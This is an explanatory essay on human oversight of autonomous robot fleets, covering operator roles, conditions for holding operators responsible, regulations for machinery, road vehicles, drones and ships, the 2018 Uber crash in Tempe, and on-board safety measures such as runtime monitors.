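# Human Oversight of Fully Autonomous Robot Fleets: Responsibility for Safety and Plan Completion

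## What the operator of an autonomous fleet is there to do

Human oversight of an autonomous robot fleet means watching the robots work and stepping in when they can't do their jobs alone. Companies now run taxis, trucks, survey vessels and inspection robots this way, or close to it. A fleet is fully autonomous when its robots carry out a mission plan without human input in routine operation. The mission plan lists the fleet's tasks, their order and deadlines, and the robot assigned to each. Routine operation covers the situations that the designers built the fleet to handle alone. An exception is a situation in which a robot cannot or should not continue by itself.

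A fully autonomous fleet usually still has an operator at a screen, who leaves the robots alone while things go well but is responsible for safety and for completing the plan. Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2024) describe this role most plainly in *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement*, which covers missions for mixed teams of drones and ground robots. They assume that the robots can carry out the entire mission by themselves, but they still make the operator responsible for robot safety and plan completion. The operator sees each robot's location, state and progress on its current task, and can take over a robot by remote control. Because of a hardware limit in their setting, the operator can watch only one task closely at a time.

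The robots in a fully autonomous fleet can carry out the planned mission themselves, but the operator is there because missions don't always go as planned. Terrain blocks routes, and robots run out of power or break down. An experienced operator may foresee such problems and change the plan before they happen.

Operators also have some reason, beyond saving labour, not to intervene in routine operation. In the simulated robot teams of *Should we get involved?*, requests took longer to complete when humans intervened, regardless of the number of robots, and less time when humans collaborated with the robots. A simulation is weak evidence about any real site, though interrupting a working robot would probably cause some delay there too.

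### An example fleet

The example throughout is an invented fleet of twenty wheeled inspection robots on an industrial site, supervised by one operator on an 8-hour shift. The mission plan gives each robot 24 inspections, 480 in all, so a robot has an average of 20 minutes per inspection, including travel. The robots' top speed is 1.5 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk. Each robot runs into an exception every 4 hours on average, and the operator needs 6 minutes to resolve it.

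Twenty robots that each have two exceptions a shift produce about 40 in total, or one every 12 minutes on average. The exceptions will not arrive evenly spaced, and determining whether one person can keep up with them requires a separate staffing calculation.

### Safe and late

Suppose one of these robots meets a hose lying across an aisle, fails to classify it, and stops. Nobody is near and the robot blocks nothing. It has reached a safe state, a condition that a robot can reach by itself and in which it poses an acceptably low risk. An hour later it is still safe, but it is three inspections behind schedule. If the deadline for one of those inspections has passed, the plan has failed even though no safety event occurred.

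Operators of driverless road vehicles describe the same split. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that if no specialist answers a truck's request for help, the truck should still remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, though its freight then stops too. Samuel Wempe, writing for Motional, said that when remote help cannot resolve a problem, the car stays in its "minimum risk condition" (the road industry's term for a safe state) and field staff may drive out to it. These are companies' accounts of their own designs, sent to a senator who was investigating them. Taken at face value, they mean that the vehicle carries most of the safety burden and people are there mainly to get the trip finished.

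Stopping is not always safe, though. Waymo's letter mentions a tool for moving a stalled car from a high-speed lane to the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. Waymo had never used it outside training, but its engineers evidently thought a car could be dangerous where it stopped. A robot can also create a hazard by stopping where it blocks an emergency exit.

An operator can also keep the plan moving at the expense of safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report that came out of those letters, recounts that federal accident investigators found a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. An operator with 40 exceptions to clear and a plan running late has a strong incentive to clear them fast. Safety should take priority, and an employer can write that into the job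 description, but contradicts it by measuring the operator only by inspections completed.

### Watching, advising and driving

An operator can do quite different things from a distance. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the terms for these tasks for road vehicles and found the same terms used for different tasks and different terms used for the same task. They start from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It defines remote assistance as giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and remote driving as performing the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

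Their own dividing line is the stage at which the vehicle uses the operator's input. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. If the software processes the input at the sensing or planning stage, the operator is giving remote assistance, and the vehicle still controls its own movement. If the input goes to the controllers or actuators, the operator is driving. The operator's equipment does not affect the classification. In one of their examples, a remote operator turns a steering wheel only to show how to treat a shadow that the car has mistaken for an obstacle. This is remote assistance because the software processes the turn as information about the scene.

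In the example fleet, an operator who tells a robot "that is a hose, you can roll over it" is giving input to the sensing stage, and one who tells it "go round by the north aisle" is giving input to the planning stage. Both are remote assistance, whereas moving the robot past the hose with a joystick is remote driving.

The distinction determines who has to avoid collisions. A remote driver has to, while under remote assistance the vehicle normally does. But Shi and colleagues point out that if the assistant declares an area drivable where the vehicle had detected an object, the vehicle may be moving outside the conditions its designers built it for, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. The assistant then has to keep watching. Calling remote assistance "only advice" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Every company in the Senate inquiry claimed that its system would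 ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey observed that the school bus case casts doubt on that.

Some companies allow both advice and remote driving. Tesla, in a reply by Karen Steakley, says it permits remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Some operator actions are neither advice nor driving, such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a halted robot to carry on. Advice, driving and these other actions all count as interventions here, since each changes what a robot or the fleet does during the mission.

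Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can only monitor effectively with a defined objective, such as something to detect, identify or react to. An instruction to "keep an eye on the fleet" does not provide one. A supervising operator's objective is execution monitoring, which means comparing what the robots are doing with the mission plan and forecasting how the mission will end.

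Many remote staff do not watch at all. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the cars, and about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That ratio of one agent to roughly 43 vehicles is a poor guide for staffing other control rooms, because the jobs differ. A Waymo agent answers a question, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool, while the supervising operator of the inspection fleet is also responsible for 480 inspections. Outsiders also cannot work out how busy the 70 agents are, because none of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its staff step in.

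People also classify these arrangements by the human's place in the control loop. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot proceed without their decision. A person on the loop watches a machine that proceeds by itself and can step in. A person out of the loop neither follows what the machine is doing nor can change it. These terms usually describe whole systems, but in a fleet they better describe one operator's relation to one robot at one moment. While the robot waits at its hose, the operator is in the loop for that robot and nominally on the loop for the other nineteen.

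In practice, operators cannot divide their attention the way this role assumes. Siboulet and colleagues report that overcommitted operators stop supporting the other robots until the critical task is over. They drew on feedback from two teams in CoHoMa II, a French Army challenge in which robots protect a command vehicle along 1.5 kilometres of simulated enemy territory. The operators could not fulfil their role under ordinary plans, which ignored their workload. Two teams is a small sample, but this was a field exercise with the same division of labour that the role assumes.

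### Supervisory control, from the sea floor to the control room

Engineers have used this division of labour, called supervisory control, for about half a century. Its best-known theorist is Thomas Sheridan of MIT. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Guiding such an arm by hand is slow when the water is murky and the signal is delayed. Supervisory control puts a computer at the remote site to read the sensors and correct the movement immediately, while the person gives occasional instructions and receives information throughout. For example, the operator orders the arm to take a nut off a bolt, and the computer controls the turning. Signal delay then slows the operator's orders but doesn't make the arm's movement unstable.

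Under this scheme, the operator plans, instructs, monitors and sometimes takes over. Some machines carry out an instruction and wait for the next, while others continue indefinitely and the operator steps in only when something needs changing. An autonomous fleet is an extreme case of the second kind, and the operator gives most of the instructions before the shift starts.

The operator of an autonomous fleet still sometimes has to take manual control. The subterranean challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, sent robot fleets into underground spaces with one human supervisor outside. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet designed for very limited human interaction and no manual control in normal operation. After some unexpected events, however, manual control was the only way to recover a robot and resume exploring. In the 60-minute final run that *Flexible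 Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) covers, the supervisor took manual control five times, and one attempt failed because communication with the robot kept dropping out. The supervisor stepped in when a person could add something to the mission, so the five attempts reflect opportunities to help as well as robots in trouble.

Commercial control rooms look similar from the outside. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company Ocean Infinity describes a small shore team that oversees several uncrewed vessels on coastal surveillance in the Middle East and intervenes when required. The company has a service to sell, but its main claim, that the autonomous system is rarely as hard to get right as the people, processes and recovery procedures around it, is believable.

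### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of what goes wrong in such control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Those are the rare, hard cases, and operators no longer get practice from the easy ones.

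She observed that an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching does not replace it, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to learn what it was doing. Someone who has to intervene quickly in an automated process has had no such preparation and decides on minimal information. A takeover also requires more skill than ordinary operation did, because it usually means that something is already wrong.

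Monitoring is no more workable in Bainbridge's account. Attention fades quickly when little changes on the screen. The operator must also check a computer that the employer installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because a person cannot verify in real time decisions that a computer makes faster and from more variables. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

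She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A new robot fleet may never have had such operators. Nobody has spent ten years driving inspection robots by hand before supervising a fleet of them.

Bainbridge was criticizing the low opinion of operators that this argument might seem to assume. A later response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), goes further and defends human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. But it also restates her point that supervisors who lack skill would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

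A better reply to Bainbridge's argument is that robots can stop. She saw that shutdown can be automated where it is simple and cheap. Her hard cases were processes that somebody has to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. A wheeled robot at walking pace is mostly an easy case, so her argument applies less to the safety half of the operator's job than it would in a cockpit. It applies fully to the other half, completing the plan, because a stop protects people but leaves the inspections undone, and restarting a stalled plan takes the diagnosis and improvisation skills that she expected to deteriorate.

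Handling forty exceptions a shift does keep an operator in practice, at least with hoses and blocked aisles, and Bainbridge allowed that frequent alarms have this effect. If better software cuts the exceptions to four a shift, it will probably remove the familiar ones, and the operator will handle the remaining four with a tenth of the practice. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, the kind that rarely needs anyone, may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

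## Settling who is responsible for what

An employer can make safety and the mission plan a supervising operator's duty with one line in a job description, but that line doesn't settle who deserves blame or who has to pay when something goes wrong.

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. The worker who left a hose in the aisle is causally responsible for the robot's stop, even if the hose had to lie there. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit. Legal responsibility means a court or regulator can impose consequences, such as damages, a fine or a prison sentence, sometimes on people who did nothing wrong. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for damage from its operation regardless of fault. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste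 des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, a fault in the vehicle's automation does not normally qualify.

In a robot fleet, at least four parties can be responsible in any of these senses. The manufacturer decides what the robots can detect, how they stop and what they report. The operating company decides how many robots one person supervises, what that person may do without asking, and how the site map looks. The plan author chooses the routes, the order of tasks and the deadlines. The operator starts the shift after all of these decisions have been made.

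One party can have more than one role. Under the European machinery law discussed below, a company that builds robots for its own use is also their manufacturer. Scheduling software may write the plan, in which case whoever configured the software or approved its output counts as the plan author. If that is the operator, they should review the plan before approving it. Nobody can check 480 inspections in the two minutes before a shift starts, and an operator who approves a plan that way takes on responsibility for it without learning much about it.

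### Four conditions for holding the operator responsible

The operator is the easiest of the four to blame because they were usually the last person who could have acted, but that does not settle whether the blame is fair. Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that moral responsibility depends on knowledge and control. An operator's control is easier to judge when divided into time, means and authority.

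An operator meets the knowledge condition if they knew what was happening and what would probably follow, or would have known by doing the job with ordinary care. This includes an operator who never looked at a clear alert, but not one whose display showed dangerous and harmless stops in the same way.

The time an operator has to respond runs from when they could first have known about a hazard until the last moment when acting would have helped. It has to be long enough for them to understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out. How long that takes depends on the hazard, so an employer can leave to an operator only the hazards that allow enough time.

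The means to change an outcome are the controls, a working radio link and the necessary information. A stop button does not provide those means when the danger is that the robot has stopped.

Authority is permission to use those means without waiting for somebody else or being penalized for using them in good faith. An operator who is formally allowed to halt the fleet, but has seen a colleague disciplined for doing so, has less authority in practice.

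If any of the four conditions isn't met, the operator is normally not to blame for the outcome, and the next person to consider is whoever could have supplied what was missing. But if operators didn't know about a problem because they muted the alerts or left the desk, that ignorance doesn't excuse them. They are to blame for that earlier choice, provided they met the four conditions when they made it.

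More than one party can meet the conditions for responsibility, and the conditions don't set how much of the blame each one bears. A company that had months to fix a bad display and didn't may be as responsible as the operator who misread it.

### A robot in front of an emergency exit

Suppose that at 14:00 one of the twenty inspection robots finds a hose in its path and stops in front of an emergency exit. Its notice reads "waiting, path blocked", the same text as for any harmless stop. The site map doesn't show exits. The operator is busy with another robot until 14:06, then spends four minutes on her phone. At 14:10 she opens the robot's camera and sees the exit sign.

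She could drive the robot clear in a minute, but company rules require the shift manager to approve remote driving, and approval takes nine minutes because the manager has to complete a checklist. At 14:12 a worker who smells gas runs to the exit and breaks a wrist climbing over the robot. The manager gives permission at 14:19, and the robot is clear at 14:20. It takes another 17 minutes to reach and complete its next inspection, which was due at 14:35, and finishes at 14:37.

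Until 14:10 the operator didn't know that the robot was blocking an exit, and neither the notice nor the map would have shown it. From 14:10 she knew, and she had two minutes and the means to move it, but she didn't have the authority. Lacking authority is a weaker excuse than lacking a joystick, because she could have broken the rule and moved the robot. Most people would say she should have done so if she had seen the worker coming. But nobody was in view, so it was reasonable to follow the company's procedure, and the company is to blame for not including an exception for emergencies.

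Her four minutes on the phone didn't cause the injury. If she had opened the camera at 14:06, permission would have come at 14:15, still three minutes too late. The delay did cause the late inspection, because with the earlier start the robot would have finished at 14:33, inside the deadline. She knew that a robot was waiting, had time to look, and needed nobody's permission to open the camera. She therefore shares responsibility for the missed deadline with the company whose checklist took up nine of the twenty minutes, but she is not responsible for the broken wrist. An incident report that recorded only "operator distracted" would wrongly blame her for the injury.

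| Party | Has to provide | In this case, answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising operator | Prompt attention to notices, use of the permitted controls, a call for help when they aren't enough | The late inspection, jointly with the company |
| Operating company | Enough staff, workable permissions, a map with exits and other no-stop zones | The injury, mainly, and part of the delay |
| Manufacturer | Safe stopping, and alerts that distinguish a dangerous stop from a harmless one | Part of the injury, less if its instructions told the customer to mark exits |
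| Plan author | Routes and deadlines that leave room for ordinary exceptions | Part of the injury, if a route avoiding the exit was available |

A company can fill in the first two columns before the fleet starts work. It should then check, for each likely exception, that the person named meets all four conditions. In this example, that check would have exposed the nine-minute checklist.

### How the law defines the role

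Lawmakers have written separate rules for factory machines, road vehicles, drones and ships, and they give the person at the console quite different jobs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, would cover the example fleet on a European site from 20 January 2027. It mostly excludes road vehicles, aircraft and seagoing ships. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode that ensures all essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". It defines the supervisor only as the person responsible for supervising that machinery. Point 3.2.4 of Annex III gives more detail, setting out the "supervisory function" that such machines must have where relevant.

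This function has to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need their intervention. It may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. If the function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. A console failure would therefore halt all twenty robots, which is safe in most places but always disrupts the plan.

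The permitted actions cover only part of the operator's job. They include backing a robot out of a doorway but not driving it to its next inspection. An operator who drives it there by joystick probably becomes a "driver", the Regulation's term for someone responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control. Advice such as "that is a hose, you can roll over it" doesn't clearly fit either category. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which of these actions its system treats as supervision.

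The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those that arise when several machines work together as one system. The Regulation's penalties apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. Because the Regulation is a product law, it describes what the supervisor's screen must offer and leaves the supervisor's own duties to workplace law and the employer.

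Germany does list those duties for driverless vehicles on public roads. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, created the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle has to operate without this person monitoring it constantly. When it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction, it stops in a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene. The supervisor has to assess the proposal and approve it if the data permit a judgement and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. The supervisor also has to deactivate the driving function at once when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to fault reports, and contact the passengers when the vehicle enters a safe state.

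These duties come close to meeting the four conditions. Nearly all of them begin with a signal from the vehicle, which gives the supervisor the necessary knowledge, and the vehicle must send it early enough for the supervisor to respond. The Act gives the supervisor the authority to act, and the vehicle must provide the means. The Act also protects the supervisor from some mistakes, because the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people.

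The other parties have their own duties under the Road Traffic Act. The manufacturer must assess the risks, show that the radio link is secure enough, declare that the vehicle meets the technical requirements and offer training. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks and store data on each intervention, including the commands sent to the vehicle from outside. Anybody asking later what the supervisor knew, and when, would need those records, so a company outside Germany would do well to keep them too. The federal government introduced a bill to amend the Act in February 2026, so a company planning a German service should check the current text.

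The federal transport ministry regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS. According to *Germany*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the remote driver follows the traffic live through cameras and sensors, whereas the technical supervisor may leave a vehicle unwatched until it sends an alert.

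The difference also matters for liability. German law presumes that a driver was at fault for an accident unless the driver shows otherwise. The Act defines the technical supervisor separately from the driver, so the presumption doesn't obviously extend to that role. An operator who switches between approving manoeuvres and driving remotely may change legal position several times a shift, and the screen should at least show which one they are in.

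The United States has only draft rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in August 2025. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists infrastructure inspection among the uses they could make possible. The draft moves responsibility from an individual pilot towards the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights, and flight coordinators would directly oversee aircraft in the air. The draft therefore separates the person who can change staffing and procedures from the person who can act on one flight, which the other rules leave to employers.

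According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version of the rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the statutory deadline was 7 December. No final rule had appeared by 4 December, so the two roles were not yet law, though a company can use them as a model.

Shipping has kept its traditional rule that the master is responsible. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has invited governments to apply its non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* to cargo ships from 1 July 2026. Under the code, every autonomous ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, in every mode of operation, and who must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control room ashore unless there are people on board.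 Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and whoever takes over must first have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation.

The Code also requires the master to verify and approve the voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system can use it. The system must then track the ship's progress against the plan and alert the master when conditions require a deviation. None of the other three sets of rules connects the supervising role to the plan so closely, but even the Code makes the master responsible for a safe voyage, not for arriving on time. Employers therefore have to use contracts and job descriptions to define who is responsible for completing the plan.

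Two provisions could carry over directly to robot fleets. One bars employers from giving remote operators any duty they can't carry out safely and effectively from the control room. The other prohibits controlling a ship from two locations at once and requires a clear indication of which location has control. In the example fleet, the screen would list each robot with the name of whoever controls it.

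Under other parts of the Code, remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and attention suggests that no amount of preparation can guarantee this. gCaptain reports that an earlier review had found the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability for autonomous decisions all unresolved. The Code covers the first two at some length but has no chapter on liability. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, which announced the Code, repeated that the master keeps overall responsibility "even if not on board the ship". The agency planned to restart work towards binding rules in December 2026.

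### The responsibility gap, the crumple zone and meaningful control

These laws all assume that someone can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias doubted this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so eventually neither its programmers nor its operator can predict what it will do. They then have too little control to be blamed fairly, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

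The most serious objection is that somebody chose to use the machine. A company that deploys robots it can't predict knows this, and it had full control over the decision to deploy them. Deborah Johnson made a related argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), that a gap isn't inevitable because people decide how to assign responsibility as they develop and adopt a technology. Matthias's defenders can answer that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for the particular injury that followed. That is true, but the remaining gap is much smaller than the one in the original argument. Strict liability closes the financial part of it without anyone having to prove fault. The European Union has also put the risk of learning machines on their makers, who must assess hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

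In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that responsibility for a failure can fall on a human who had little control over the automated system. She argued that, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She drew on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

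The main weakness of her idea is that it only describes a pattern of blame. Operators sometimes do have control and sometimes are careless, and the concept alone isn't enough to distinguish a scapegoat from a negligent employee. The four conditions help make that distinction. An operator who was blamed despite lacking one of them was a crumple zone, while one who had all four was not, or at least not only that.

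Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for good human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A robot that treats an emergency exit as ordinary floor fails this condition, because its behaviour doesn't reflect its owners' reason to keep exits clear. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

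On this view, control doesn't require a person to operate the robot directly, which suits an autonomous fleet. A well-designed robot can be under meaningful human control even while its operator is idle, but an attentive operator may not be enough if the robot is badly designed. The account is hard to apply because designers, managers, operators and bystanders have different reasons, and it doesn't settle whose should win when they conflict, as safety and punctuality do in a late shift. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, so a company could name its operator as that person and call the system controlled, while the operator remained a crumple zone. To prevent this, the company would have to show that the named person has the necessary understanding and ability, and the account gives no way to measure either.

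### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but engineers had added a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, so the audible warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while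 its software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the collision. The investigators concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber had contributed through its inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against the complacency that automation produces. Her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying that she had only been listening to a television show and had been looking at a work device.

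In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Based on the investigators' findings, Vasquez met all four conditions. She would have known about the danger had she been watching, as her job required. She would probably have had time to act, and she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them. Her duty to watch continuously matters because the car's warning alone would have given her far too little time.

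Uber also met the conditions for responsibility. Its managers had months to act, while the driver had seconds. They knew, or should have known, that a person alone in a car that mostly drives itself will stop paying attention, and they had the means and authority to keep the second crew member or check on their drivers. The evidence supports shared responsibility, although only the driver faced a criminal penalty.

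Matthias's responsibility gap is hard to find here. The software's failure followed from decisions that engineers had made and could have examined, such as the one-second delay, rather than from rules the machine had rewritten for itself.

Elish's account fits the case better, but only partly. Prosecutors charged the person nearest the crash and not the company, which is the pattern she described. But Vasquez had more control than the typical person in a moral crumple zone, and the federal report criticized Uber at length, so the company did not escape blame in the public record as it did in the courts.

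The test of meaningful human control gives the clearest assessment of the system. The system failed at tracking because the car didn't respond to the most obvious reason its makers had, which was to avoid hitting people wherever they crossed. Having a human in the driver's seat didn't fix that. However, the test doesn't show how to divide the blame between Vasquez and her employer, so it would have been of little help to a prosecutor.

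Vasquez had a poor defence on knowledge or time because she had only one car to watch and its pedals were under her feet. The operator of the example fleet supervises twenty robots over a radio link and is allowed to leave most of them unwatched, so she would often have a good defence that she didn't know about a hazard or had no time to act. Her employer therefore can't count on her as the last protection against a fast-moving hazard, and would have trouble justifying it afterwards if it did.

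## Deciding which hazards to leave to the operator

An operator isn't to blame for harm she had no time to prevent, so a company shouldn't leave her hazards that develop too fast for her to stop. To sort hazards, the company can compare the time before harm with the operator's full response time, which runs from when the hazard first becomes detectable until her command reaches the robot and takes effect. If the response takes longer, the robot has to handle the hazard without her, however good she is.

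### Comparing the times

Suppose an inspection robot is moving at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second when a person steps out 3 metres ahead. The robot will reach the person in 2 seconds. Assume that the radio link adds half a second and that the operator needs 10 seconds to notice the person, 15 to understand the scene and choose an action, and 3 to act. In those 28.5 seconds, the robot would travel about 43 metres. Slowing the robots down isn't a practical solution, because a robot would have to move at about 10 centimetres per second to take that long to cover 3 metres. But the robot can stop in time if it brakes on its own. If it decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it stops in 1.5 seconds, after travelling a little over 1.1 metres.

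The 28.5 seconds are an assumption, and a company should measure the figure in its own control room. Published reaction times for drivers are far too short for this purpose. In an analysis of a robotaxi crash in San Francisco, released by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent lists average reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. But those drivers are already looking at the road. The supervising operator may be looking at a different robot, and when several robots need help at once, the response to a new hazard is delayed further. It is safer to compare the time each hazard allows with one of the operator's slow response times than with the average.

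A battery that drains too fast gives the operator much more time to respond. Suppose a robot will run flat in 25 minutes and stop wherever it is, and its charger is 400 metres away, a drive of about four and a half minutes. The operator has roughly 20 minutes to send it there, which is enough even if she first has to handle two other exceptions that take 6 minutes each. She may also have a better plan than the robot, such as fitting in an urgent inspection on the way. The robot still needs a default in case nobody answers, such as driving to the charger when it has 10 minutes of charge left.

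For some hazards, nobody knows how much time the operator has to act. When the robot in the earlier example stopped in front of an emergency exit, twelve minutes passed before a worker had to get out, but it could as easily have been twelve seconds. The operator should clear the exit quickly, but the company can't rely on her being quick enough, so the robot has to avoid stopping there at all.

### What the robots have to do alone

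Avoiding collisions is the most obvious job for the robot. The sensors, computer and brakes that do it have to be on board, so that a radio failure can't disable them. They should also be as separate as possible from the software that plans the route. Otherwise the error that sends a robot towards a person might also stop it from braking.

Limits on area and speed prevent some hazards. The company can mark halls that the robots may not enter, and places such as exits and fire doors where they may pass but not stop. Each robot must store these limits in its own memory and obey them without outside instruction. A lower speed limit where people work greatly shortens the stopping distance. The same brakes stop a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second in about 13 centimetres.

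If a robot loses contact with the control room, the operator can't act on any of the hazards the company left to her, and the robot must handle all of them at once. Robots usually detect the loss by checking for a short signal that the control room sends every second or so. If several signals in a row fail to arrive, the robot has to operate as if nobody can see it or stop it.

If a robot loses its link during an inspection, carrying on would keep the plan on time but only makes sense if the robot can handle every likely hazard on the route. Stopping at once is simpler but may leave the robot in a doorway. Driving back to where the link last worked often restores contact, provided the way is still clear. A reasonable default for the example fleet is to drive slowly to the nearest marked stopping place and wait. On a European site, the manufacturer would have to confirm that the law allows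 even this, because the Machinery Regulation bars a machine from operating while its supervisory function is inactive.

A robot with a serious fault may be unable to reach the safe state its designers prefer, so they need to provide several safe states. Cruise ranked five degraded states for its cars and gave each its own response. A similar scheme would suit the inspection robots.

| Condition | What the Cruise car does | A similar rule for an inspection robot |
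|---|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Keeps working for the rest of the shift | Finishes its inspections and reports the fault |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip under tighter limits if needed, then returns for repair | Finishes the current inspection at reduced speed, then returns to its dock |
| Fault that could make driving unreliable | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside | Drives to the nearest marked stopping place |
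| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on its backup system, steering out of high-risk areas | Leaves a doorway or crossing at a crawl, then stops |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane | Brakes at once and sounds an alarm |

This scheme ranks the vehicle's own faults. It doesn't cover a vehicle with no faults whose usual safe state is dangerous in a particular place, as happened in San Francisco.

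### Runtime monitors and shields

The software that steers a modern robot is too complex for engineers to test in every situation. They can instead add a runtime monitor, a smaller program that checks the robot's behaviour while it works and intervenes when necessary. A well-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The robot has a main controller, which is capable but hard to verify, and a backup controller simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. In an inspection robot, the backup might do nothing but brake in a straight line. The monitor repeats the following steps many times a second:

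1. It reads the robot's position and speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It takes the command that the main controller proposes and calculates where the robot would be one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it discards the command and gives control to the backup.
5. Once the danger has passed, with some margin to spare, it returns control to the main controller or waits for the operator to release the robot.

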